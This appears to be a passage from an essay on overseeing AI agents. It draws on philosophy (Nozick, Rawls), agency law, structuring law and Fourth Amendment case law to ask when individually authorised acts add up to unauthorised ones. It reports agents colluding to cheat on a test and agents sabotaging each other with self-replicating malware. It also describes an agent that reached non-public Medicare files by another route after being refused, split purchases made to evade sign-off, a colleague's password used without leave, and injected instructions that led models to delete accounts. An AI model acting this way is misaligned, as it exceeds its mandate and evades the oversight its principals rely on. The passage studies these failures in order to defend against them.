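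It is harder to tell how much the group changed its members. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may mostly have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another had uploaded malicious data, so the group's influence had limits. To measure that influence, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same test without letting them communicate, then compare the results. In a related comparison of skill, Anthropic found that a coordinated group of agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents did with the same amount of computation. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where defenders respond and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

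The incident gives some support to both sides of the 2018 debate. The agents faced the pressures Christiano had in mind, as they were trying to do well on a test and persuasive ideas spread among them. OpenAI also believes that training its agents to work as subordinates of other agents made them more willing to defer to their peers. This supports Christiano's view that misalignment has specific causes. But OpenAI hadn't prevented those causes, and some came from training meant to make agents better at working together. That supports Yudkowsky's doubt that developers can increase a group's abilities without adding such pressures.

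The agents' supposedly isolated environments weren't isolated, which is the most worrying fact for an overseer who approves agents separately. Even a thorough assessment of one agent would have been based on a false premise if it assumed the agent was working alone. The agents' similarity made this worse, because a reason to misbehave that persuades one agent is likely to persuade many others. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, so that the same reasons are less likely to persuade the monitor.

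Cutting off communication would have made the July attack harder, but it wouldn't make every group safe. Whiff and Poof do badly because they can't talk. Agents can also harm each other's work through the environment they share. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert the same body of code to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop each other and shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. An overseer who read any one agent's instructions would have seen a routine programming job.

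## Is a chain of authorised acts itself authorised?

Even if overriding their marketing manager made the company money, the two advertising agents had no right to do it. Unlike effects, which can accumulate in ways nobody foresees, an entitlement seems like it should carry over unchanged from one step to the next. For example, if every past sale of a house was valid, the latest buyer owns it, however many sales there were.

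The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of justice on this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". He compared just steps to valid inferences, which never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarters

Nozick's main argument is about the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution of wealth the reader considers just, such as equal shares for everyone. Chamberlain agrees to play for a team on condition that each spectator drops a quarter into a box for him. By the end of the season he has collected a million quarters, or $250,000, and the shares are no longer equal. Yet the spectators were entitled to their quarters and gave them willingly, and people who stayed at home have as much as before.

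Anyone who calls the new distribution unjust has to explain how the injustice arose. *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers, 2017) sets out the philosopher Eric Mack's version of this challenge. A critic who finds fault with the payments is judging the distribution by its history, as Nozick does, while one who objects only to the result has to accept that a million innocuous payments can produce an injustice.

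That conclusion isn't absurd, since six individually harmless orders together exceeded the purchasing agent's budget. Whether it is true depends on what "just" means. If a just distribution is simply one that arose through just steps from a just start, Nozick's principle is true by definition but can't rule out any outcome. The budget invariant, by contrast, was useful because it excluded every state above $5,000. If justice also concerns the resulting relations between people, someone has to show that each payment preserves justice. Cohen (2009), in *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, remarks that Nozick was so confident of his formula that he applied it without arguing for it.

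### What the fans agreed to

Cohen, a socialist philosopher, denied that the fans had agreed to the outcome. A fan who will pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play may not want him to end up with everybody's 25 cents. One reason to limit what people own, however they came to own it, is that great wealth gives them power over others. A fan at the gate knows the price of one game but can't see how much power a few people will gain from a million such payments and thousands of similar deals. Cohen suggested that the outcome is just only if the parties would still have agreed had they foreseen it.

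That condition is too strict. Nearly everyone who buys a losing lottery ticket would have kept the money had they known the result, but their loss isn't unjust. At the basketball game, a fan who foresaw everything might still pay, because her own quarter makes no noticeable difference to Chamberlain's power. She is like one of Eve's advisers, who each control a single piece of the apple.

Cohen's point about outsiders is harder to answer. What people can do with their money depends on how much others have, so those who took no part can lose out even though, as Nozick says, they still have their own shares. If a few rich people can outbid everyone for the houses near a good school, a family that never went to a game has lost something, though its savings are the same. Children born later are affected too. Neither the family nor the children agreed to anything, so the fans' consent can't justify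 what happens to them.

In another of Cohen's examples, nobody makes a deal. My rolling pin rolls out of my front door, down the hill and into your kitchen. You mistake it for one you had mislaid and keep it. Nobody has behaved unjustly, but you have something that belongs to me. A defender of Nozick can answer that an accident isn't a just step. That is a fair reply, but it means that a just step requires more than the absence of wrongdoing, and an overseer who looks only for wrongdoing will miss some illegitimate results.

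### Fair agreements that remove fair conditions

Rawls (1978) argues in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that an agreement is fair only under certain background conditions, such as each side having other options. Many separately fair agreements, together with social trends and luck, can gradually remove those conditions. This argument doesn't depend on ignorance or accidents.

Suppose ten furniture firms in a town employ carpenters, and over twenty years one firm buys the other nine, each at a price the seller is happy with. Carpenters hired after the last sale sign the same contract for the same wage as the first carpenters did, but they can no longer go to nine other firms in town instead. Nobody cheated anyone in the nine sales, but together the sales took away the choice of employer that had made the early contracts fair.

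This damages Nozick's principle more than an objection to the final distribution would, because the later steps themselves stop being fair. The contracts don't show this change, so someone who reads only them will approve the last as readily as the first.

Rawls gave the job of keeping the distribution fair to what he called the basic structure, the way the major institutions fit together to assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. He didn't think stricter rules for individuals would help. The owner selling the fourth firm can't work out what the sale will do to carpenters fifteen years later, so a rule requiring it would be unworkable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he treated a fair distribution as a background matter for constitutional and legal provisions. Competition law might stop the later purchases, for instance,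 so that everyone else could make deals without worrying about the whole economy.

An overseer can divide the work in the same way, giving each agent simple rules and tracking the shared totals itself. But Cohen later objected to Rawls that just rules don't make a society just if people use every choice the rules leave them to their own advantage. An agent that looks for gaps in its rules would create the same problem.

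### The libertarian reply

The philosopher Gordon Barnes had argued that many deals like Chamberlain's could lead to extreme inequality and so harm other people. Rodgers and Rodgers reply that Nozick had already allowed for this. He adapted a condition from John Locke, that nobody may acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off, and he seems to have extended it to transfers. A series of transfers that hurt someone as much as a forbidden acquisition would therefore break the condition.

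Mack adds that people may not use what they own in ways that severely nullify other people's ability to put their talents and energies to work. People can respect this limit even when nothing is left to acquire. Mack's example is Hong Kong, where nobody can claim unowned land any more but people have far more opportunities than before. Rodgers and Rodgers don't claim to settle whether real markets would respect these limits, but they point to the work that Nozick and Mack cite. Nozick relies mostly on economic theory, and Mack on two economic histories that credit private property and freedom with making societies richer.

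The reply shows that libertarians needn't ignore consequences, but it also weakens the principle. If a series of transfers can be unjust because of what it does to someone, then confirming that each transfer was voluntary doesn't establish that the series is just. Somebody has to look at the total, or the test for each transfer has to consider the earlier ones, as the budget check does.

*Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* makes the principle easier to defend by narrowing what it claims. It interprets justice, as Nozick uses the word, to cover only the enforceable duties that people owe to individuals. Chamberlain's wealth could then be just but still regrettable, and he might have a duty to share it that nobody may enforce.

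Mack also argues that people can't know what is theirs under a theory that requires a particular pattern of wealth, and Rodgers and Rodgers defend this argument. If your neighbours spend all their money while you save yours, a rule of equal shares could require you to hand some over, although you took nothing from them. This is a serious problem, and overseers face a version of it. Permission to place an order is of little use if the company can declare the order unauthorised weeks later because of what the agent bought afterwards. However, the company can avoid this by announcing beforehand how the total will limit later orders. Rodgers and Rodgers accept that people can plan around taxes that don't try to preserve a specific distribution.

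### Authority on loan

Even if Nozick is right about property, his principle doesn't cover an agent's spending. The fans gave their quarters away, so Chamberlain may spend them on whatever he likes. A company that gives its purchasing agent a $5,000 budget still owns the money. The agent spends it for the company's purposes, and its mandate can change or end while it is working.

Lawyers have long had rules for this when the agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises American case law, and courts often follow it. Under its definition, an agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to do it. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable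 person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the definition doesn't apply directly to AI agents. It is still a good test of legitimacy because it connects what an agent may do to what its principal wants.

An act can therefore fit the wording of a permission and still exceed the agent's authority. The company permitted any order under $1,000, and that wording covers each of the six $900 orders. Whether the agent had authority to place a particular order depends on what it knew at the time.

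| What the agent knows | Orders it has authority to place |
|---|---|
| The budget is $5,000, and the office's needs come up one at a time | The first five |
| The office needs $5,400 of desks at once, and the agent splits the purchase to avoid asking for sign-off | None |
| The manager has raised this month's budget to $6,000 | All six |
| The orders are for a new office, and the manager cancels the move after the third | The first three |

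In the first case, the agent has spent $4,500 after five orders and can't reasonably believe the company wants it to spend another $900. The sixth order is wrong because of what the agent knows when placing it, which answers the earlier worry that it differs from the first only in its date. In the second case, the agent knows the company wants a person to look at large purchases, so even the first order is part of a plan the company would reject. A check based only on the price and the running total would allow five of those orders.

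Actual authority also covers acts that the principal never mentioned but that are necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, such as paying a delivery charge. Long tasks would be impossible otherwise, but this can also lead a chain of acts astray. Suppose the purchasing agent needs the size of a room, so it looks for the floor plan. The plan is in a locked folder, so it looks for a password, finds a colleague's in some meeting notes and uses it. Each act helps with the one before, and finding the floor plan is a normal part of buying desks, but no reasonable agent would think the company wanted it to use a colleague's password. To be authorised in this way, an act has to be incidental to what the principal wants, not just to the previous act.

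Whether the company has to pay for the sixth order is a separate matter. A supplier who reasonably relied on the company's own signals that the agent could buy desks may be able to hold the company to the deal under a rule called apparent authority. The company may also ratify the order by accepting it afterwards. This gives the order the legal effect of an authorised one, but it doesn't change what the agent was entitled to believe when it placed the order.

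### Passing a mandate on

An AI agent often starts further agents and gives them parts of its task. In the *Restatement*, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Nor can an agent pass on more authority than it has. If A₁ is the set of things the company allows its agent to do, A₂ what the agent allows a subagent, and A₃ what the subagent allows an agent of its own, then

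A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If each handover stays within the mandate of the agent making it, the last agent can't receive a kind of permission that the company never gave the first. In this respect legitimacy composes well, and an overseer can check a long chain one link at a time.

Amounts are different, because the agent can copy a limit when it should divide it. Suppose the purchasing agent starts three subagents and tells each that the monthly budget is $5,000. None of them has a larger budget than the company set, but together they could spend $15,000. The agent has to split the $5,000 among them or count all their spending against a single $5,000 limit.

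The purpose of an instruction can also get lost as agents delegate. The manager tells the agent to buy desks for the new office, provided that the move goes ahead. The agent tells a subagent to buy forty desks by the 28th, and the subagent tells another agent to find the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time. Each instruction is a sensible summary of the previous one, but the last agent doesn't know about the condition. If the manager cancels the move, the last agent may go on negotiating, which is reasonable given what it was told, because the condition was left out in the handovers. Every agent in the chain needs to know the condition, or else something has to stop them all when it fails. IMDA recommends recording who delegated what to whom, which helps an auditor find where the condition was dropped, but the record has to include the purpose and conditions as well as the permissions.

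### Is the missing authority visible?

These examples fit an argument by Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They contrast harmful content with harmful action. Disinformation is equally harmful, they write, whoever asked for it, so developers can train a model to recognise and withhold it. A command to delete user 7731 isn't harmful as text. It is harmful if nobody authorised the deletion, and the command doesn't show whether anybody did. They write auth(a) for the authority that action a uses and A for the authority the user granted. An action shows restraint if

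auth(a) ⊆ A

They conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because A isn't in the text the model reads. Software outside the model has to store A, compare each proposed action with it, and then allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person.

Their evidence comes from three earlier studies. In one, developers had trained a model to reject malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It did well on a standard benchmark, but when a retrieved document included an instruction to demonstrate account deletion by removing a user, as part of "QA testing", it complied in 78% of such attacks. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Another study tested models without this training and without an adversary. They used only the authority they needed in under 15% of requests,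 often because the broader tool required fewer details. A tool that works on one folder requires the folder's name, for example, whereas one that works on the whole account may require no details.

This is good evidence that current models often overreach and that some training makes them worse, but it doesn't establish that the information is missing. The model refused to delete the account before the extra training, so the text must have contained something it could use. A request to tidy one folder is also evidence of how much authority the user meant to give. Models that choose the account-wide tool anyway may be failing to use that evidence, and better training or better tools might fix that.

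The contrast with content is also less sharp than Li and Zhao suggest. Defamation depends partly on whether the statement is true, and a leak depends on who was entitled to read the message, yet they list both among the harms that depend on the output alone. The scheduling assistant's offer of slot 11 was harmless as text, but it could give away a confidential interview.

A weaker version of their claim still holds. An action by itself doesn't show whether the agent was entitled to take it, so whoever judges it needs to know the mandate. This is a strong reason for a check outside the model, because such a check can compare the action with the true mandate even if a hidden instruction has misled the agent.

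The check still has to deal with composition. If A is simply "orders under $1,000", all six orders pass. The mandate needs to change as the agent uses it:

auth(aₜ) ⊆ Aₜ

where Aₜ is what remains of the mandate just before step t. The budget check already does this for spending. Somebody also has to update Aₜ when the manager cancels the move. Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody has a general way to specify A for open-ended tasks, or to say how it passes to subagents. Software can compare a price with a remaining budget, but it can't easily determine what a company would want in a situation that nobody mentioned, and that is often what actual authority depends on. For those cases, a model or a person has to interpret the mandate, and they will sometimes get it wrong.

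### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the agent's task was to compile publicly available data on medical spending. When it was denied access by one route, it tried another. Arora thinks the monitoring system should have treated that as a warning sign.

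Requesting data from a website is an ordinary act for an agent with this task, and the request can look much the same whether or not the data are public. To that extent, the case supports Li and Zhao. But the task, as Arora describes it, included the words "publicly available", and the agent met the refusal while working. Together, these gave reason to doubt that the agent was entitled to the files, so the trajectory contained evidence of missing authority that no single request did.

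A refusal doesn't by itself make a second attempt unauthorised. If a download link is broken, getting the same figures from another government page is good work, and a monitor that stopped all second attempts would stop a lot of it. The test is whether the people responsible for the data had opened the second route to the public. How clear this was to the agent depends on its exact instructions and on what the refusal said.

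Even a clear instruction from the user couldn't have authorised access to the Medicare files. The user can let the agent spend the user's own money or read the user's own calendar, but only those responsible for the files can let anyone open them. When an agent deals with other people's systems, the user's permission is only one of the permissions it needs. An overseer who checked each action only against the user's wishes could approve every step of an intrusion.

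Arora also describes how an agent's scope can grow gradually. The agent gains access to one tool after another, and nobody reconsiders whether it still needs them all for the original task, until it does "far more than anyone originally signed off on". This can happen even if somebody approved every addition. To judge whether the resulting powers are legitimate, the overseer has to compare all of them with the task, which requires a written mandate. Arora warns that many organisations have only a vague sense of good behaviour to check against.

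### Handing over one task at a time

Nozick described a chain of reasonable choices that leads to a government. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, he imagines people without a state who buy protection from competing agencies. Disputes are easier to resolve if both sides use the same agency, so clients keep moving to the largest one. It then takes control of its remaining rivals, which Nozick thinks it may do if it compensates the people this disadvantages. The result is a minimal state that, on his account, came about without violating anybody's rights. But it holds no elections and no longer faces the competition that kept its prices down and its service good, so the clients who chose it one by one now have little influence over it.

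*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that something similar could happen with AI. People could lose their influence over society through many small handovers, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. A company replaces some of its staff with AI, an official relies on an AI system's analysis, and a reader lets an assistant choose the news. Each has a good reason, since the system is cheaper or better, and anyone who refuses may lose out to a competitor.

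Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and they are often less responsive to what their citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that if AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to respond to people. In that case, they expect that people's losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another until they were irreversible.

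This is Rawls's worry, but Rawls relied on laws and public institutions to restore fair conditions when private agreements eroded them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, those institutions are among the things people hand over. Handing over work is also more than delegation if nobody can reverse it. A company that gives its accounts to an AI system and then dismisses everyone who understood them has in effect given the work away, although it may never have decided to.

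One objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about all this and help them organise against it. That would help, but a firm that knows the danger may still automate because its rivals do. Governments have dealt with such competitive pressure before, for example by limiting working hours for every employer at once, though they would have to act while they still depended on voters.

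People can also lose their jobs without losing influence. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians court them, and people who owned shares in the automated companies would have both an income and a say. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because many people own very little, and today's pensioners live in countries whose governments still need other citizens to work and pay taxes. Past experience is another reason to doubt that automation will reduce people's influence. People have handed tasks to machines and large organisations for two centuries and have mostly become richer and freer. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that people remained necessary throughout. Nobody can yet test on a whole society whether that will change.

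Someone who accepts Nozick's principle might say that if every handover was voluntary, nobody has a complaint about the result. Mack's version of libertarianism doesn't support this so easily, because people who could no longer affect the world around them would have lost what his limit protects. But his limit applies to how each owner uses their property. If ten thousand companies each automate a few hundred jobs, no single company has nullified anyone's powers, so each has kept within the limit.

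## Deciding which actions to judge together

Whether people have lost influence to automation can depend on whether we judge ten thousand companies one at a time or all together. We face the same choice with the actions of a single purchasing agent. Suppose the agent places its six $900 orders while furnishing a new office. It does so in three runs of two orders each, with two runs in the last week of September and one on 1 October.

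| What the overseer adds up | Total | Over $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| One order | $900 | No |
| One run | $1,800 | No |
| A calendar month | $3,600 in September, $1,800 in October | No |
| Any 30 days | $5,400 | Yes |
| The whole task | $5,400 | Yes |

Judging more actions together isn't always stricter. If the company replaced its monthly limit with one of $60,000 a year, the new limit would allow $5,400 of spending in one month as long as spending was lower in other months. If other departments run copies of the agent, the company also has to decide whether one copy's spending counts toward another's limit.

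Courts have long had to decide when to join separate acts, because people often have something to gain by keeping them apart.

### Three tests from tax law

In US tax law, the step transaction doctrine allows a court to tax several formally separate steps as one transaction. It dates back to the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*. *The Tax Adviser* quotes the Tax Court's description of a typical case, in which a taxpayer wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax. The court may then ignore the stops. Courts have used three tests to decide when to combine steps, and each would treat a different set of $900 orders as one transaction.

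| Test | It joins steps if | Six $900 orders it would join |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Taking the first step already committed the person to the later ones | Six deliveries under a contract that the agent signed at the start |
| Mutual interdependence | One step would have been pointless without the others | Six sections of a single conference table |
| End result | The person meant all along to reach a particular outcome through these steps | Six separate desks that the agent planned from the start to buy |

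The binding-commitment test is the narrowest. The Supreme Court once suggested that the doctrine couldn't apply without such a commitment, but according to California Tax Lawyer (2002), most courts found that far too rigid. Someone can fully intend to take six steps without having promised anyone to take them. Wood LLP, a law firm, says courts also consider how much time passed between the steps.

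The Tax Court applied the interdependence test in *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*. The taxpayers had claimed charitable deductions for selling three parcels of land to a conservation group for less than their value. The tax authority argued that the deductions should fail because the three transfers were interdependent. The court allowed the deductions because the group could have bought any one parcel without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided. Six desks for six employees are independent in the same way, since each desk is useful by itself. An overseer who relied only on interdependence would therefore miss an agent that had deliberately split up a purchase of desks.

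None of the three tests groups six orders for unrelated needs that arise in the same month. Yet those orders also exceed the budget, which covers everything the agent buys that month, whether or not the purchases are related. The company needs a fixed budget period as well as a way to recognise related purchases.

### Splitting on purpose

US banks must report cash deposits over $10,000 to the government, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. Suppose a shopkeeper with $18,000 from honest sales deposits $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow so that the bank won't file a report. He could lawfully have deposited the whole amount at once, but a section of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime, called structuring, to split it up "for the purpose of evading" the report.

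A baker who deposits $9,000 every Friday because she earned that much that week commits no offence, although her bank statement may look much like the shopkeeper's. To tell them apart, a court needs evidence of why they made the deposits, such as a message to a friend or a bag containing the other $9,000.

Whether the deposits count as structuring depends on their purpose, but a fixed dollar threshold can affect the punishment. FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 5324* shows that the maximum prison sentence rises from five years to ten if, for example, the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

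An agent that splits a $5,400 purchase of desks into six orders to avoid sign-off is acting like the shopkeeper. So is an agent that splits an $1,800 purchase in two for the same reason, even though the total is well within budget. Placing six orders does not resemble structuring if the six needs came up separately.

### How much watching makes a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. As the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2012) explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, courts traditionally judged each step of an investigation by itself and found no search unless at least one step was a search. If an officer moved a stereo to see its serial number and then wrote the number down, a court would decide separately whether each act was a search.

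A federal appeals court departed from this approach in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had used GPS to track the car of a suspected drug dealer, Antoine Jones, for 28 days. The Supreme Court had held in 1983 that people driving on public roads can't reasonably expect their journeys to be private, but the appeals court held that the 28 days of tracking together were a search. It reasoned that no stranger would observe all of someone's journeys, and that the full set reveals far more than any one of them. For instance, a visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but it reveals more if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. Kerr named this the mosaic theory.

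According to Lawfare, another judge, David Sentelle, objected that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that privacy is additive. Two journeys can support a conclusion that neither supports alone, just as two hospital agents can together publish a record that neither could publish alone.

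The Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had carried out a search, but the majority's reason was that they had physically attached the tracker to the car. Five of the nine justices signed separate opinions supporting some form of the mosaic theory. Justice Alito wrote that the police had "surely" crossed the line before the four-week mark, but he didn't say where the line was. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned at least seven days of phone location records, the Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements.

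Kerr thinks courts should reject the theory because they have no good way to decide how long is too long or which acts to combine. Suppose they settled on seven days of tracking:

- If a tracker records for one hour a day over four weeks, is that 28 days or 28 hours?
- If police track someone for five days, drop the case, and track him for three more days years later, do they reach eight?
- If state officers track someone for five days and federal officers then do the same, does anybody add the two together?
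- Does a day of following someone on foot count like a day of GPS?

Kerr also points out that combining many small observations used to count as good police work, because that is how officers gather enough evidence for a warrant. If courts have to broaden protection, he would rather they ruled that certain steps are always searches. Lower courts were divided over the mosaic theory in 2020, according to Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, and Kerr described them as still split in 2026 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument*.

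The U.S. Supreme Court has since made the question of duration unnecessary for phone location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for a bank robber had obtained Google's records of phones near the scene, covering at most two hours. The government argued that so little data couldn't amount to a search. The Court disagreed, because Fourth Amendment protection applies even before an intrusion has gone too far. Kerr prefers this kind of rule, although his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) had argued that obtaining these particular records probably wasn't a search.

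Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests it may end the mosaic theory in practice, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it narrow and incremental. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Draft Article* (2026), Kerr calls it a blockbuster that courts could extend to every kind of record that companies hold.

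An overseer can use the same solution. A company can require approval before an agent opens any personnel files, instead of deciding how many it may open before it has in effect profiled an employee. This protects employees without anyone having to decide which actions to judge together, but somebody has to approve a lot of harmless requests.

The mosaic theory would judge the six orders together whatever the agent's purpose, because together they exceed a limit that no single order exceeds. Kerr's questions about time and about different investigators then apply to months and to copies of the agent. But the company can answer them in advance by announcing that the budget covers a calendar month and all copies. A court usually has to set the limit afterwards, in a case where nobody knew what it was. Kerr's objection is therefore more serious for judges than for overseers, though any unit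 the company picks will be partly arbitrary, as the orders on either side of 1 October show.

### Acts with a common purpose

The end-result test and the law on structuring both group acts by what the person was trying to do. The classic account of this kind of grouping is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man is pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. He moves his arm up and down to pump, pumps to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. Anscombe argues that this is one action with four descriptions, and that the last description covers the others because he does each thing in order to do the next.

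Asking "why?" also helps decide whether to judge acts on different days together. Monday's desk order should be judged with Tuesday's if the agent placed it as part of getting $5,400 of desks without sign-off, but not if it placed it because an old desk broke.

Michael Bratman, who advised the self-torturer to stick to his plan, explains how acts can belong together before most of them have happened. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. Once people adopt a plan, they stop reconsidering the question it settles, look for ways to carry it out, and rule out options that would get in the way. The shopkeeper's plan connects his first deposit to the second even if the police arrest him before he can make the second one. An overseer who judges plans has less to judge than Portmore's maximalism requires, because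 a plan covers only what someone has decided to do, not everything they could decide now.

Grouping actions by intention misses harms that nobody planned. The six unrelated orders have no common purpose, and neither do the small favours that eventually led the company to lose a supplier. Intention helps to identify a split purchase, but a running total is still necessary.

### What can replace an agent's intention?

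An AI agent can often state its plan or its reasons, but these may not explain what it does. The loan agent in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues wrote about an applicant's finances while conveying her nationality through its tone. An overseer therefore needs something other than intention, which the law uses, to decide which actions to judge together.

A stated plan can still serve as a commitment. If the agent has to submit its plan before starting, a person can approve the planned actions together, and the overseer can investigate any action that doesn't fit. The plan may leave out an action, but the omission becomes visible when the agent takes that action.

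The overseer could also group actions by the task the principal assigned, which is on record regardless of what the agent was doing. This works well for judging whether the agent acted legitimately, because an agent's actual authority depends on what its principal wants. But it doesn't help with an agent that uses several tasks to pursue its own goal.

Software can also trace which actions depend on each other, as when an agent emails a summary of a file it has just read. This applies the interdependence test without guessing at motives. It has the same weakness as that test, since it wouldn't group the orders for six separate desks, which don't depend on each other.

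An experiment would be more informative for split purchases. The overseer could give the agent the same task twice in a simulated shop, requiring sign-off for orders above $1,000 the first time and above $10,000 the second. If the agent places six orders under the lower threshold and one order of $5,400 under the higher one, the threshold explains the splitting, even if the agent wrote down other reasons.

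Such a result wouldn't prove that the agent has a plan in Bratman's sense. Training may have reinforced small orders only because they went through more often. Whether the agent has a plan would matter if we wanted to blame it, but the company loses the sign-off it asked for either way. Of the four substitutes, this test comes closest to purpose as the law on structuring uses the term. But it requires repeated runs, and the overseer has to suspect which rule the agent is avoiding.

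### Safety records that restart with each run

Whatever unit the overseer chooses, someone has to keep a record for as long as it lasts. Many safeguards keep no such record. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in a loop. In each round, the agent looks for work related to a goal, carries it out in one or more runs, saves the results and decides whether to continue. The researchers know of no safeguard of the usual kind that carries its risk assessment from one run to the next.

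Their main theorem concerns what a monitor inside the runs can see. Let Vᵢ be everything it sees in round i of N. Suppose the whole sequence V₁, …, V_N has the same probability distribution in a harmful series as in a harmless one. Then

P(alarm in the harmful series) = P(alarm in the harmless series)

The monitor's alarms depend only on its input, so if the same inputs occur equally often in the harmful and harmless series, it raises alarms equally often in both. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful series must therefore also raise an alarm in 95% of the harmless ones, and this is true however capable the model is.

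For example, the purchasing agent may place six $900 orders over six rounds in a month when the budget is $5,000, or in a month when the manager has raised it to $6,000. The total is $5,400 either way, which exceeds only the first budget. If only the finance department's system records the increase, a monitor can't tell the two months apart by keeping a running total or even by comparing all six rounds. Comparing runs was enough to expose the scheduling assistant's leak, but here the monitor has to consult the finance system.

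The theorem assumes that the two series look the same, which restarting the record doesn't guarantee. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent's memory may bring earlier events into a later run, where the monitor can see them. They also show that a monitor with outside evidence can detect every harmful series without false alarms, but this result assumes that the evidence always differs between harmful and harmless series. How often real series look alike is an open question.

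### A limit that doesn't grow with the number of runs

Wu and colleagues also built a system, LoopHarness, that keeps one safety record for the whole job. Let U be the total number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments that nobody approved. They prove that the expected value of U satisfies

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ

where B is the number of suspicious actions at which the system stops the job, m is the most irreversible actions it permits in one round, and δ is the smallest chance that a checking model catches a round in which the fixed rules have missed an unauthorised action.

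Fixed rules are enough to identify some unauthorised actions, such as those outside the agent's declared scope. At most B − 1 of these can happen before the last test that lets the job continue, and at most m more before the next test stops it. The remaining unauthorised actions satisfy the rules, so only the checking model can catch them. This takes an average of at most 1/δ rounds containing such actions, with up to m of them in each round.

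If B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8, however many rounds the job takes. If instead nothing ever stopped the job and every round had at least a 1% chance of an unauthorised action, we should expect at least 100 such actions in 10,000 rounds.

The bound depends on three assumptions:

1. Every irreversible action goes through a gate that counts it, and no round can contain more than m.
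2. Whatever has happened before, the checking model has at least a δ chance of catching a round with an unauthorised action that the rules missed, and catching one stops the job.
3. The count of suspicious actions never goes down.

The assumption about the checking model is the hardest to verify. If δ were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the bound in the example would rise from 8 to 204. In tests against attackers who knew how the defence worked, the system stopped at least 51% of attempts in every variant, or 39% when the checking model had the same role as the agent. Wu and colleagues warn that these figures don't directly estimate δ. The part of the bound that covers the fixed rules, B + m − 1, doesn't depend on the checking model.

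Even if all the assumptions are true, eight unauthorised payments could be a disaster. The actions that only the checking model can catch fit the wording of the mandate but not what the company meant by it, so the company can reduce their number by writing the mandate more precisely.

In 1,000 simulated attacks, 0.1% succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88% to 98% against the other systems tested. LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the corresponding harmless tasks. But the team had designed each of the five kinds of attack to violate a rule that one of LoopHarness's components enforces, so the 0.1%, like the zero for the guard that counted disclosures, mainly shows that the system works as designed. On a separate set of attacks, which left more evidence inside single runs, ordinary safeguards let through only 6.2% over 20 rounds and LoopHarness let through none. All the results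 come from one choice of models and one random seed.

### What a wider view costs

A warning that stays on the record can also stop legitimate work. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing warnings about certain kinds of violation, and in a test of this situation it never finished all the remaining harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest letting an authorised person clear a specific warning. That would keep one false alarm from ending a month's work, if someone is available to investigate it.

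Loss of privacy is a bigger problem. A record long enough to show patterns in an agent's conduct also exposes much of its user's life. In United States v. Jones, 28 days of GPS tracking produced over 2,000 pages about where Jones drove, and an assistant with access to someone's email and calendar would produce a far more intimate record. An AI company would have to link the activity of uninvolved customers to detect a harmful project that someone has split among many accounts. The overseer can limit the intrusion by storing only what it needs to check a requirement, such as the running total for a budget.

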